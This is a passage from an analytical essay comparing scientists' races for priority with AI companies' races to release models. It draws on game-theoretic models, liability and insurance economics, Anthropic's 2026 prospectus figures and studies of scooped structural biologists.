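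Tan answers a related objection, drawn from work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found that two players can settle on restraint if the harm from an AGI disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. He replies that their players decide whether to race at all, while his are already racing and assume their rival will accelerate. The reply is consistent, but it makes his conclusion depend on what each player expects the other to do. If a developer could verify that its rival had stopped, or was far from being able to deploy, the fifth premise would fail. Tan accepts this. He expects verification to slow the race while both players are far from AGI, but thinks it could set off a sprint near the end.

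Tan's model also concerns a single prize and ruin that harms everyone equally. Ordinary releases seldom carry such stakes, and when a model causes limited harm, the company responsible should suffer more than its rivals. But some of the damage is shared. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic's prospectus warns that a serious accident involving any frontier AI could hurt its business through public backlash and new regulation, even if its own models were not to blame. This shared loss cancels out, as ruin does in Tan's model, because a developer can't escape it by being careful while others are careless.

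Tan predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race either, since they leave the prize as large as before. The pauses after the incidents of 2026 are some evidence against this, but they were short, and a developer that resumes at full speed has not changed its behavior. For now, a developer's own exposure to harm seems to be a real but weak reason for it to be careful. That reason is strongest when the developer is well ahead and weakest when it distrusts its rivals.

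### Who can stop a racer

The chemists who worked on fluorine answered to nobody. Today, a scientist usually needs approval from an ethics board before experimenting on people, and from a biosafety committee before working with a dangerous virus. These reviewers gain little or nothing if the scientist wins the race, but many work at the scientist's institution, so they may still have loyalties.

Funders can stop a racer too. From 2014 to 2017, the US government suspended funding for some experiments that could make flu viruses more dangerous. A journal can refuse to publish work that breaks ethical rules, which takes away the reward the scientist was racing for. Courts can act afterwards, as a Chinese court did when it imprisoned He Jiankui for editing the embryos of children who could not consent.

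Outside review often fails. Regulators and an ethics board had approved the trial in which Gelsinger died, and reviewers can judge only what researchers tell them. The bird-flu teams had finished their experiments before the dispute over publication began. But in each case someone outside the research team had the power to halt the work, and either used it or came close to doing so.

Frontier developers mostly decide for themselves whether to release a model. They publish frameworks describing the dangers they test for and the safeguards they will apply, then judge their own compliance. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and can't guarantee that it will judge correctly. Its staff may be conscientious and better informed than any outsider, but they work for the company that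 gains from an early release, so they face the same commercial pressure they are supposed to resist.

The laws in force in late 2026 only partly change this. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Developers do not need the state's approval to release a model, and the penalty for a violation is at most $1 million. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to Hindustan Times, or about $1 million every sixteen minutes. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

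Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. It can also require the provider to restrict or withdraw the model in Europe. For AI developers, this is the closest equivalent to the FDA's power to halt a trial. But a company can release a new model without the Commission's approval, whereas a researcher cannot give an experimental gene therapy to the first patient until regulators have reviewed the plan.

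Science and AI differ less in s than in outside control. A laboratory that caused a pandemic could never pay for the damage, so nearly all of the harm would be an externality, as it would be for an AI developer that caused a catastrophe. The public's main protection from the laboratory is that other people can refuse it permission or money in advance.

### Damages larger than the company

Liability, unlike permission, lets the developer decide and then makes it pay for the harm it causes. In principle, the developer then bears the whole expected harm (s = 1) and takes a shortcut only when the gain exceeds it. In practice, victims may be unable to prove that the developer was at fault or that its model caused their loss. Even if they can, the company may not have enough money to pay them.

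A company cannot pay damages beyond its assets, so the threat of larger damages does nothing to make it more careful. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in his 1986 article *The Judgment Proof Problem*. To illustrate the scale, Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 June 2026, or about $132 billion in total, according to the prospectus quoted in Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

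A company with exactly that much to lose might consider a shortcut that would save it $3 billion but add 1 percentage point to the probability of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. The shortcut adds $10 billion of expected harm, so it is bad for society. But the company can lose only $132 billion, so its own expected loss is about $1.3 billion. That is less than the $3 billion it saves, so it takes the shortcut. In the shortcut rule, s is about 0.13 here.

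The real Anthropic has more at stake than its cash. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* predicts that investors will value the company at more than $1 trillion, and its owners could lose all of that if damages bankrupted it. With that much to lose, they would face an expected cost of about $10 billion from a $1 trillion accident and would refuse the shortcut. Shavell's problem would then arise only for harms larger than the company's whole value. But a high valuation is an unreliable safeguard because much of it depends on staying ahead. Owners who expect to fall behind and lose most of that value anyway have less to fear from a lawsuit.

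Trout adds that empirical studies of environmental harm have found strong evidence of the problem. He also says that a company close to bankruptcy may spend more on safety than expected, since the money would otherwise go to its victims. But this effect shrinks as accidents become less likely, so it helps little against rare catastrophes.

### What insurance could add

An insurer can correct the problem by charging in advance. If the company in the example had to insure the full $1 trillion, and the insurer could see whether it had taken the shortcut, taking it would raise the premium by at least $10 billion, so the company would do the check. It would never buy such a policy voluntarily, because it would be paying to cover losses that bankruptcy already spares it. Trout therefore favours a legal requirement to insure, and cites research on oil and gas drilling in which such a requirement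 improved results.

Trout also says which harms the requirement should cover. Customers already give a company some reason to make its product safe, so insurers can add less by covering harm to customers. They can do most about rare disasters that strike outsiders, where there is no market pressure and people tend to be overconfident. He would therefore confine the requirement to catastrophes and have the few major developers buy cover from a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which the insured companies own together. He would not let a developer satisfy the requirement through an insurer that it owns alone, since it would be promising to pay itself.

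A mutual insurer would also give developers a financial reason to inspect one another, because all the members would pay for one member's accident. Someone outside each company would then examine its safety work before an accident.

Trout works for a company that sells insurance for AI, which is a possible conflict of interest, though he says the company did not fund the research. He takes seriously the main objection to insurance, that a developer with a policy has less to lose from an accident and may take less care. Insurance therefore improves safety only if the insurer monitors the developer well enough to outweigh this effect. It also covers only accidents, not deliberate wrongdoing.

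The larger obstacle is that insurers do not sell enough coverage. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, citing a *Financial Times* report, put OpenAI's insurance for new AI risks at only about $300 million, or 0.03 percent of the damage in the example. OpenAI was considering setting aside investors' money instead. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Requiring companies to carry as much insurance as insurers can afford to provide would help with accidents that cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, but the largest accidents would still present the problem Shavell described, in which the company responsible cannot pay for all the harm.

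To avoid relying on payment after a disaster, Tan proposes that a developer deposit a large sum before deployment and forfeit it for deploying an AGI without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing goes wrong. Only the player that deploys would lose the deposit, so the loss does not cancel out as shared ruin does. Tan calculates that the deposit would have to be twice one player's loss from ruin, or 400 in the example, and he concedes that no company could raise that much for a true catastrophe.

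His own description of the scheme implies a smaller figure. In his equation, the developer pays only if its AGI proves unsafe, which happens 20 percent of the time in the example. If the developer is certain to lose its deposit for deploying without a certificate, a deposit of 80 deters it as strongly as a 20 percent chance of losing 400. The deposit would still be enormous when ruin means the loss of a civilisation, but a developer might be able to afford one set for a severe accident that people survive. The scheme would also need an independent body that could tell a safe model from an unsafe one.

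## Is the reward reputation or money, and does it matter?

Fines, deposits and insurance premiums discourage shortcuts by making them cost money, so they suit racers who compete for money. Scientists compete mainly for credit, but the motives overlap, because credit earns scientists a living and AI companies also want the honour of being first.

### How credit becomes a salary

Starting in 1975, Bruno Latour spent two years watching biologists work at the Salk Institute in California. He and the sociologist Steve Woolgar described the laboratory in *Laboratory Life* (1979). Publishing papers gave the biologists credibility, which helped them win posts and grants. The grants paid for the equipment and assistants they needed to produce data for more papers. Latour and Woolgar compared the biologists to investors who reinvest their profits. On this view, scientists want recognition largely because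 it lets them keep working, and a scientist who loses one race has fewer resources for the next.

Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt measured part of this cycle in *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (2018). They compared young Dutch researchers whose grant applications had scored just above the cut-off with those just below it. The two groups were almost equally promising, but over the next eight years the narrow winners raised more than twice as much research money, partly because the narrow losers applied for fewer grants.

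Universities pay scientists a fixed salary, partly for teaching, and let priority determine the rest of their pay. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David explained why in *Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994). An employer can't easily see how hard a scientist is working, so it rewards results, and it rewards the first discovery because a second discovery of the same thing adds little. But if pay depended on priority alone, a scientist could work for years and earn nothing, so universities also pay the fixed salary.

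The fixed salary protects a tenured professor much better than a young researcher on a two-year contract. Paula Stephan points out in *How Economics Shapes Science* (2012) that even established medical researchers in the United States often have to raise much of their salary from grants. Credit for discoveries helps them win the grants that pay them.

Some universities pay researchers directly for publishing. Chinese universities paid an average of about $44,000 in 2016 to the first author of a paper in *Nature* or *Science*, according to a 2017 survey of their policies by Wei Quan, Bikun Chen and Fei Shu. Chiara Franzoni, Giuseppe Scellato and Stephan compared countries in 2011 and found that cash bonuses were associated with more submissions to *Science* but not with more accepted papers. The bonuses seem to have led researchers to submit more papers without improving their work, though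 countries that introduce bonuses may also differ in other ways.

### The CRISPR patents

A discovery can also be worth money in its own right. Since 1980, US universities have been able to own patents on inventions from federally funded research, and they usually share the royalties with the inventors. Scientists can also found companies and keep shares in them.

CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, offered scientists both reputation and money. In June 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues showed in *Science* that they could direct a bacterial protein to cut chosen DNA in a test tube. The University of California and its partners had applied for a patent about a month earlier. In January 2013 Feng Zhang's team at the Broad Institute in Massachusetts reported using the tool in human and mouse cells. The Broad applied for a patent after California did,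 but it paid for a faster examination and received its patent first, in April 2014. Doudna, Charpentier and Zhang all helped found companies.

The two rewards then went to different people. Doudna and Charpentier shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In 2022 the US patent office decided that the Broad was first to invent the use of CRISPR in plant and animal cells, where most of the commercial value lies. An appeals court ordered the office to reconsider part of that decision in May 2025, thirteen years after the experiments. By then, the company that markets the first approved CRISPR treatment had agreed to pay $50 million upfront for a licence connected with the Broad's patents.

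The Lithuanian biochemist Virginijus Šikšnys received neither reward. He sent a similar result to *Cell* in April 2012, before Doudna and Charpentier's paper came out in *Science*, but the editors rejected it. His paper appeared elsewhere more than two months after theirs.

It's hard to say how much of the hurry in 2012 came from patents, because the same scientists would have hurried for the credit anyway. But money clearly affected the order of events. In Europe, publishing before applying for a patent generally forfeits the patent, so scientists who want one have to keep the result quiet until they have applied, while those racing only for credit have no such reason to wait.

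### What Anthropic earns from new models

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. It reported $16.3 billion in revenue for the first half of the year, about fourteen times the figure for a year earlier, according to Financial Express. An amended filing reported revenue of $16.9 billion for the third quarter, according to Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic’s S-1*.

The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026) reports that 83 percent of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from customers paying for what they use. Many customers can therefore reduce their spending at any time, and the five largest account for about a quarter of revenue.

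The revenue also comes mostly from new models. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* quotes Anthropic's statement that models released from April through September 2026 brought in over 80 percent of revenue from July through September. An ordinary software company can sell a product for several years after developing it, but Anthropic has to keep paying for research to maintain its sales. OnlyCFO therefore suggests counting some of that research as a cost of serving customers. Counting half of it would lower Anthropic's gross margin for the first half of 2026 from roughly 85 percent to about 55 percent.

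The 80 percent figure shows how quickly customers switch to new models, and they could presumably switch to a rival almost as quickly. It doesn't mean that a late model would cost Anthropic 80 percent of its revenue, because many customers would have gone on paying for the old models if the new ones hadn't existed.

Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 give some idea of what happens when a rival catches up. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* describes OpenAI gaining ground with its coding tool, Codex, whose daily use had risen tenfold since early August. Zvi also thinks Anthropic's models had become less attractive relative to their competitors. Anthropic's revenue still grew by about 45 percent in the quarter, down from about 145 percent the quarter before. Part of the slowdown may have been seasonal, and large customers were also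 trying to limit what their engineers spent on AI. Falling behind for a few months seems to have slowed Anthropic's growth but not driven away its existing customers.

### Computing that Anthropic must pay for

Anthropic has promised to buy or lease computing capacity to train and run its models. It left the total blank in the October filing and supplied it on 2 November. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, relaying a report by *Fortune*, puts the total at $895.4 billion through 2045. Cabot Wealth reports that nearly $450 billion of this is due by the end of 2030. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives a slightly higher total of $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing.

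Other press totals are lower because reporters added up individual contracts and chose different ones. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* gives $417 billion for chips and servers that Anthropic has committed to rent since late 2025, leaving out deals that it can cancel or has only planned. *The Wall Street Journal*, which Zvi quotes, reported about $450 billion in cloud agreements over the next seven to ten years. That matches the amount due by 2030 only by coincidence. *The New York Times* reached $807 billion by including deals that Anthropic can cancel, as Muppidi and Hirsch explain in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*.

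Anthropic can avoid some of these payments by ending its deal for SpaceX's chips, worth about $3.1 billion a month, on 90 days' notice from early 2027. But it can leave its contracts with Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft only in cases such as a default or a serious breach by the supplier. These contracts total about $431 billion, based on the amounts listed in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If Anthropic buys less from Google than it promised, it must pay the difference, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

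### How fixed payments make a late release more costly

A fixed bill matters to a company because it stays the same when sales fall short. It doesn't always give the company a reason to hurry, since it is the same size whether a model comes out in March or in June.

A company that rents computing by the hour can rent less when sales are low. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving customers for every dollar of revenue. If it could cancel that computing at will, a lost dollar of sales would cost it 85 cents. If it had to pay for the computing anyway and had no other use for it, it would lose the full dollar. In the shortcut rule, having to pay anyway raises g, the racer's private gain per unit of time, by about a sixth.

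The larger danger is running short of money. Anthropic has agreed to spend nearly $450 billion between October 2026 and the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year, while its revenue in the third quarter was equivalent to about $68 billion a year. Payments will start lower and rise as suppliers deliver the capacity, which gives Anthropic time to grow, but Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* estimates that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars for the company to recoup that spending.

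If a model came out three months late and Anthropic's quarterly revenue stayed at $16.9 billion instead of growing another 45 percent, the company would lose about $7.6 billion in revenue. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and in November it received about $79.4 billion from its share sale. The loss would equal roughly 3 percent of that total, so one late model would not bankrupt the company. Several late models in a row, with computing bills rising each year, could leave it dependent on new investors and lenders.

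Those lenders may charge more just when the company needs them. Anthropic can issue up to $42 billion in notes to Broadcom to help pay for its leases. UA.News reports that the interest rate is normally 9 percent but rises to 13 percent if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. With the full amount outstanding, the increase would add about $1.7 billion a year in interest. The notes could then also convert into shares at 85 percent of the market price, diluting the other shareholders.

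Under a condition like this, the value of saving time depends on how close the company is to its revenue target. Saving two weeks matters little if the company is far above or far below the target, but a great deal if it determines whether the company meets it. That is when a manager would be most tempted to shorten a test. Scientists face a similar situation when a contract or grant is about to end.

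For now, a shortage of computing capacity reduces the effect. Anthropic says customers want more than it can supply, so releasing a model late would probably not leave its machines idle. That protection will weaken as the capacity Anthropic has ordered arrives.

### Staff and investors

Many people at an AI company also have a financial stake in the race. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, received total compensation of about $17.96 million in 2025. His salary was $654,167, less than 4 percent of the total, and shares and options made up a substantial part of the rest. Each of the company's seven founders planned to sell about $250 million in shares in the public offering, according to Mint. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees, and many technology companies pay much of their staff partly in shares.

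Share values depend on what investors expect, so they can fall even when a company is growing fast. In mid-August 2026, shareholders were talking of valuing Anthropic at $2 trillion. By October, after growth slowed to 45 percent in a quarter, they expected about $1.5 trillion. An employee's shares worth $4 million at the August valuation would have been worth $3 million at the October one. Some of the fall probably reflected a weak stock market.

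Since Anthropic's listing, its employees have been able to see the share price every trading day. The company sold its shares at $83 on 18 November. They opened the next day at $111.50 (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*) and closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Scientists get no such daily valuation of their prospects, and may wait months for a referee's report and years for citations.

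Having many shareholders on the staff does not necessarily put more pressure on the people who choose the release date, since most employees have no say in it. The founders together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, so outside investors can't easily force them to hurry. The founders have also made non-binding pledges to give away 80 percent of their shares, though they may still want those shares to be worth as much as possible.

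On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure", but a promise made on such a day is weak evidence. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* provides somewhat better evidence, reporting that Anthropic had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. The company also warned investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to less cautious competitors.

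### A dispute over gold medals

AI companies also race for credit, and they sometimes quarrel over it much as scientists do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each gave an experimental AI model the problems from the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which each country's best school-age mathematicians attempt six very hard problems. Both models solved five of the six and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal.

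OpenAI announced its result first, on 19 July, and published its proofs, which three former Olympiad medallists had marked. Google DeepMind announced its result two days later, after the Olympiad's own markers had graded its answers. Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, said it had waited because the Olympiad's board had asked all AI companies to hold off until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their applause. Another company, Harmonic, said the board had asked it to wait until 28 July.

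Noam Brown of OpenAI gave a different account. He said OpenAI had not been working with the Olympiad, but he had told one organiser about the result before announcing it, and the organiser had asked him to wait until after the closing ceremony. He said OpenAI did wait, and nobody had asked for a longer delay. Both accounts could be true if the board had made the longer request only to the companies whose work its markers were grading.

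The dispute was also about who could award the medal. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind pointed out that the official markers follow guidelines that outsiders don't have, and that losing a single point would have reduced the gold to a silver. OpenAI saved time by not using the official markers but risked an embarrassing correction, as scientists do when they race for priority. A marking mistake would have hurt OpenAI's reputation and perhaps annoyed some students, but it would not have endangered anyone.

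OpenAI said at the time that it would not release a model with this level of mathematical ability for many months, so it was competing for something other than immediate sales. The companies have since moved from solving contest problems to claiming new mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In October it published 722 mathematics manuscripts from the same model, which it had still not released.

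This credit is also worth money to a company, because a famous result can attract researchers and impress customers. The researchers may want the recognition for themselves, since many trained as academics. Recognition and money each help bring the other, much as Latour and Woolgar described at the Salk Institute.

### What each kind of winner has to reveal

Because a scientist has to publish to win credit, other scientists can look for her mistakes. She is therefore more likely to suffer for a careless shortcut that spoils the work, which raises s, her share of the loss in the shortcut rule. Publication doesn't catch every error. Scientists also often keep their work secret until they have secured the credit, but they can't keep it secret forever and still get credit for it.

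Users will discover many of an AI model's faults, but the company can keep its methods secret, so users can't see which tests it skipped. A company that wants credit as well as revenue can publish only the part that earns the credit. Mathematicians could check OpenAI's Olympiad proofs line by line, and many of the 722 manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can check. But these proofs don't show how OpenAI trained the model or how carefully it tested the model for dangerous behaviour.

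A company can even profit from a model that nobody outside has seen. Tom's Hardware calculates that at most 27 percent of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers. At least $5.9 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. In September, the models wrote 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code. Zvi reads the company's prospectus as a plan to use the models to speed up the development of their successors, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

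Internal deployment lets a developer benefit from a model before releasing it. A scientist who holds back a finished paper for another month of checks gets no credit during that month, whereas a developer that holds back a release loses sales but can already be using the model to build the next one. The developer should therefore be more willing to extend pre-release tests. But those tests don't protect anyone from what the model does inside the company, and a developer that relies on internal deployment has a reason to shorten the checks it runs before deploying the model internally.

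Secrecy doesn't give a company a long lead. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. According to Mint, these customers probably include other AI companies that train their own models on answers from Anthropic's. The research institute Epoch AI, cited by TechCentral.ie, estimates that models anyone can download are on average only about four months behind the best closed ones. A company whose lead lasts a few months has more reason to use it quickly.

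Requiring AI companies to publish their methods would let outsiders check their work, but it would also help rivals catch up and could spread dangerous capabilities. Gan's formal model of competing labs includes a case in which the labs publish all their findings.

### Does money create more pressure than credit?

The sums in AI are much larger than anything a scientist can win, and they come with obligations. An AI company that falls behind may owe a supplier billions of dollars for computing it can't use, while a biologist who publishes a month late has no such debt. Thousands of employees and investors gain if an AI company stays ahead, but a scientific discovery usually enriches only the scientists who made it and their institutions. An AI company can also use money to move faster by hiring more people and buying more machines, whereas a scientist may only be able to work longer hours.

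But large sums create pressure only in proportion to what the racer already has. The $7.6 billion from the late model in the earlier example is about half a percent of a company worth $1.5 trillion. A hypothetical postdoctoral researcher with a year left on her contract could raise her chance of a permanent post from 10 percent to 40 percent by publishing first. That one result would be worth nearly a third of the career she wants, so she has more to lose from a delay, as a share of her prospects, than Anthropic's owners do. The gap would be smaller if the late model also frightened investors, who had already cut their estimate of the company's value by 25 percent after one quarter of slower growth.

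Investors can also hold stakes in competing companies, whereas a scientist can't buy a share in a rival's paper. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic while building AI models of their own, so either would recover some of its loss if Anthropic beat it. But a late model would hurt some companies more than others. Google could rely on its advertising revenue, while Anthropic gets substantially all its revenue from AI.

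An AI developer is therefore not necessarily under more pressure than a scientist just because the reward is money. A young researcher near the end of a contract may have a stronger reason to hurry than a manager at a rich company with several products. A company that depends on one product and must reach a revenue target to keep its loans cheap may have a stronger reason than either.

When the reward is money, governments have more ways to reduce the pressure, though the details matter. In the invented case with the larger reward, from the start of the comparison, the racer took the shortcut because it gained 10 and expected to bear 8 in harm. The table shows what a tax or a fine would do.

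| Policy | Gain after tax | Expected cost to the racer | Shortcut? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | Yes |
| 30 percent profit tax, with damages deductible | 7 | 5.6 | Yes |
| 30 percent profit tax, with damages not deductible | 7 | 8 | No |
| Fine with an expected cost of 3 | 10 | 11 | No |

A profit tax deters a company from taking shortcuts only if the company can't deduct the damages it pays. Otherwise, the tax reduces the gain from a shortcut and the cost of the damages by the same proportion. A fine works if it is large enough and the authorities are likely to discover the shortcut. Universities and funders can also punish a careless scientist, by retracting a paper or refusing a grant, but they can't easily adjust the penalty to the size of the risk.

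Credit is sometimes easier to share than money. In July 1858 Darwin's friends arranged for his work and Wallace's to be read at the same meeting of the Linnean Society in London, and both men received credit. Two AI companies that agreed to divide their customers between them would probably break competition law.

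## How much does the runner-up lose?

Darwin and Wallace shared the credit for natural selection because friends arranged it. Today, editors and readers decide how much credit scientists who finish second receive, and they give more than those scientists expect. An AI company's loss from a late release is harder to measure. It depends on how quickly customers switch, what the leader keeps after a rival overtakes it, and whether a better model helps its owner build the next one sooner.

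### Finding the teams that lost

Comparing pairs of similar papers understates the runner-up's loss because it misses every team that gave up after losing. Hill and Stein's *Scooped!* (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2025) avoids this problem by using the Protein Data Bank, the same archive as in their study of haste. A team deposits its finished structure there at about the time it submits its paper. The archive keeps the structure secret, even from the journal's reviewers, until publication, usually two to six months later. If the team never publishes, the archive releases the structure after a year anyway, so abandoned projects leave a record too.

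Hill and Stein looked for proteins whose structures two or more teams had deposited before any became public. The team whose structure came out first won the race. Each team had finished before it could see the other's result, so the runner-up would probably have published first if the winner had not existed. They found 1,611 of these races in the archive between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 percent of all projects.

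In one race, biologists at Leiden University collected their data on an enzyme complex in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But the Irvine team deposited its structure in March 2013, one week before Leiden did. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years. Leiden's appeared two months later in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39.

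The winners' reputations don't seem to explain much of their citation advantage. Winners were somewhat more likely to work at a top-50 university, and their track records predicted about 6 percent more citations than the losers'. But the structures from the two teams were about equally good, and the results barely changed when Hill and Stein adjusted for the teams' experience, location and past success.

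### What second place costs a scientist

The runner-up's paper received 21 percent fewer citations than the winner's over five years. The winner got 56 percent of the two papers' combined citations and the runner-up 44 percent, so only about 12 percent of the total depended on who won. The runner-up's chance of appearing in a top-ten journal fell from 32 percent to 26 percent. Its chance of being published at all fell by less than 3 percentage points, from 88 percent.

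Journal editors seem to cause most of the loss in citations. When both papers in a race reached a ranked journal, the runner-up received 16 percent fewer citations, but only 4 percent fewer when Hill and Stein compared papers in the same journal. Of the runner-up papers published in journals such as *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, 90 percent were already under review when the rival's structure came out. Editors apparently rarely accept a paper once they know someone else has published the result.

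The loss also depends on how late the runner-up is. Papers that came out within a month of the winner's lost no citations, while those about eight months behind lost half. Some of this difference may arise because teams that expect little from a paper take longer to publish it.

If lateness itself causes the loss, a scientist loses very little by briefly checking a result. A two-week check can change the winner only when a rival finishes during those two weeks, and the team that checked is then at most two weeks behind. Journals review papers at different speeds, so the gap may grow before publication. A scientist who was going to lose anyway also falls two weeks further behind. Even so, the records don't fit the usual fear that a brief delay could lose a team nearly all its credit.

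Teams that lost earlier had time to respond. Hill and Stein also studied teams that had collected their X-ray data but not yet deposited a structure when the rival's appeared. These teams took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams that lost after depositing. They tended to add more structures, write more about what the protein does, and use the winner's published structure to help solve their own. Their papers received 28 percent fewer citations than the winners', a somewhat larger loss than for teams that had already deposited. But the comparison includes only teams that chose to continue, so it may understate how much teams lose when they are beaten early.

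Reputation can matter more than finishing first. A well-known laboratory that beat a little-known one received 65 percent of the citations to the two papers, but a little-known laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46 percent.

Scientists on losing teams also received 20 percent fewer citations to their other papers over the five years after the race. The gap was 34 percent for novices, who had first published no more than seven years earlier, and 16 percent for more experienced scientists. Novices who lost were also 12 percent less likely to publish again in the life sciences. Losing scientists who stayed in the field published about as many papers as the winners, so they mainly lost attention. The estimates after ten years are smaller but too imprecise to show whether the effect fades.

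### What scientists expect to lose

Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project, and 822 replied. Because the researchers asked about a top-journal paper that loses its race soon after submission, the fairest comparison is with similar races in the archive, which the table shows alongside the figures for all races.

| | Biologists' estimate | Similar races | All races |
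|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing a race before publication | 27% | 8% | 3% |
| Chance that the runner-up still publishes | 67% | 98% | 85% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 14% | 21% |

The biologists were too pessimistic on every measure. Multiplying their estimated chance of losing by their estimated loss gives an expected loss of about 16 percent of a paper's citations. The same calculation for similar races gives about 1 percent. Part of the gap may be due to how scientists define being scooped, because a biologist may feel scooped by a paper that overlaps with hers without describing the same protein. Also, only 9 percent of those invited replied, and worried scientists may have been more likely to respond. Neither explanation seems likely to account for a difference this large.

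A scientist decides how much to hurry before she knows who will win, so her decision depends on what she expects to lose. In the invented project used earlier to illustrate Hill and Stein's model of haste, a scientist with no rival works for 2.4 years. If she thinks there is a 50 percent chance of a rival and believes, like the surveyed biologists, that a runner-up gets 41 percent of the winner's credit, she works for 1.5 years. If she knew that the runner-up gets 79 percent, she would work for 2.0 years and the quality of the result would be about 8 percentage points higher. Her mistake about the reward therefore accounts for more than half of the time she cuts from the project.

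Managers of AI companies may make the same mistake, as OpenAI's December 2025 "code red" over a rival's progress might suggest. But they have better information about sales than scientists have about citations, since they can see customers' usage change within days of a release. They have much less evidence about whether a lead will last for years.

### Sales lost to a better model

The leading AI model seldom stays ahead for long. Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many test results, changed leader 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median leader held the lead for about seven weeks.

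How much revenue moves when the leader changes depends on the customers. Many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage, and can also end their contracts with little or no notice, Kahn reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). In June 2026 the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver, slightly less than its second-quarter revenue.

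Competitors also push down prices. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that OpenAI cut its prices by 80 percent in July 2026 and that Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20 percent in September. The Chinese company Moonshot offered a model at half the price of Anthropic's latest Opus. Morningstar, an investment research firm, calculates that the price of processing text fell by 97 percent between the end of 2024 and autumn 2026. That is about 15 percent a month if the fall was steady, though some of the fall probably reflects customers moving to cheaper models. A company that releases late therefore has to sell at lower prices, though even an early release can command a high price only briefly.

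On Vercel, a platform where developers build websites and apps, freely downloadable models processed 13 percent of the text in April 2026 and more than half in August. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Developers apparently moved large amounts of routine work to cheap models while continuing to pay Anthropic for work they considered more valuable. This suggests that a company can keep most of the spending on one platform, at least for a while, even after losing most of the traffic.

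Anthropic's growth slowed in the quarter that included August. Zvi blamed part of the slowdown on three unpopular Opus models. He expected Anthropic to recover by the end of the year because he thought its newer Opus 5.5 was the best model available. If he is right, the company lost some growth for a few months and then had a fair chance to regain it.

Anthropic's existing customers have also increased their spending. The Indian Express reports that for every $100 they spent on Claude a year earlier, they were spending about $900 by September 2026, even after counting those who had left or cut back. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 in a year rose from about 950 to more than 11,900. These figures rule out mass departures, but they don't show that customers are loyal. In a market growing this fast, a company can spend nine times as much with Anthropic and still give most of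 its new business to OpenAI.

Switching may also take more work than the contracts suggest. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) reports a survey of 500 US executives in which 47 percent said their businesses would stop working properly if their main AI supplier shut off its service the next day. But a planned change is much easier than a sudden one. In summer 2026 Anthropic switched off its top models for everyone because it had no faster way to obey an order to block foreign nationals from using them. Jan Karstens, a technology executive, told ITPro that teams prepared to lose any supplier barely noticed, while everyone else had to scramble.

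Considering only sales, a company that releases two weeks late loses roughly two weeks of the extra revenue that a leading model brings. It keeps most of its other revenue, so the race is far from winner-take-all. The loss grows with the delay, much as it does for scooped scientists, so a short safety test should reduce revenue only slightly.

### What the leader keeps

A company can use a brief lead to secure customers for years. Anthropic has been trying to move its business customers to multi-year contracts that they can't cancel, with lower prices in exchange for a minimum spend. A customer who signs while Anthropic has the best model must keep paying after a rival releases a better one. If most customers signed such contracts, a release just before they chose a provider would be worth far more than one just after.

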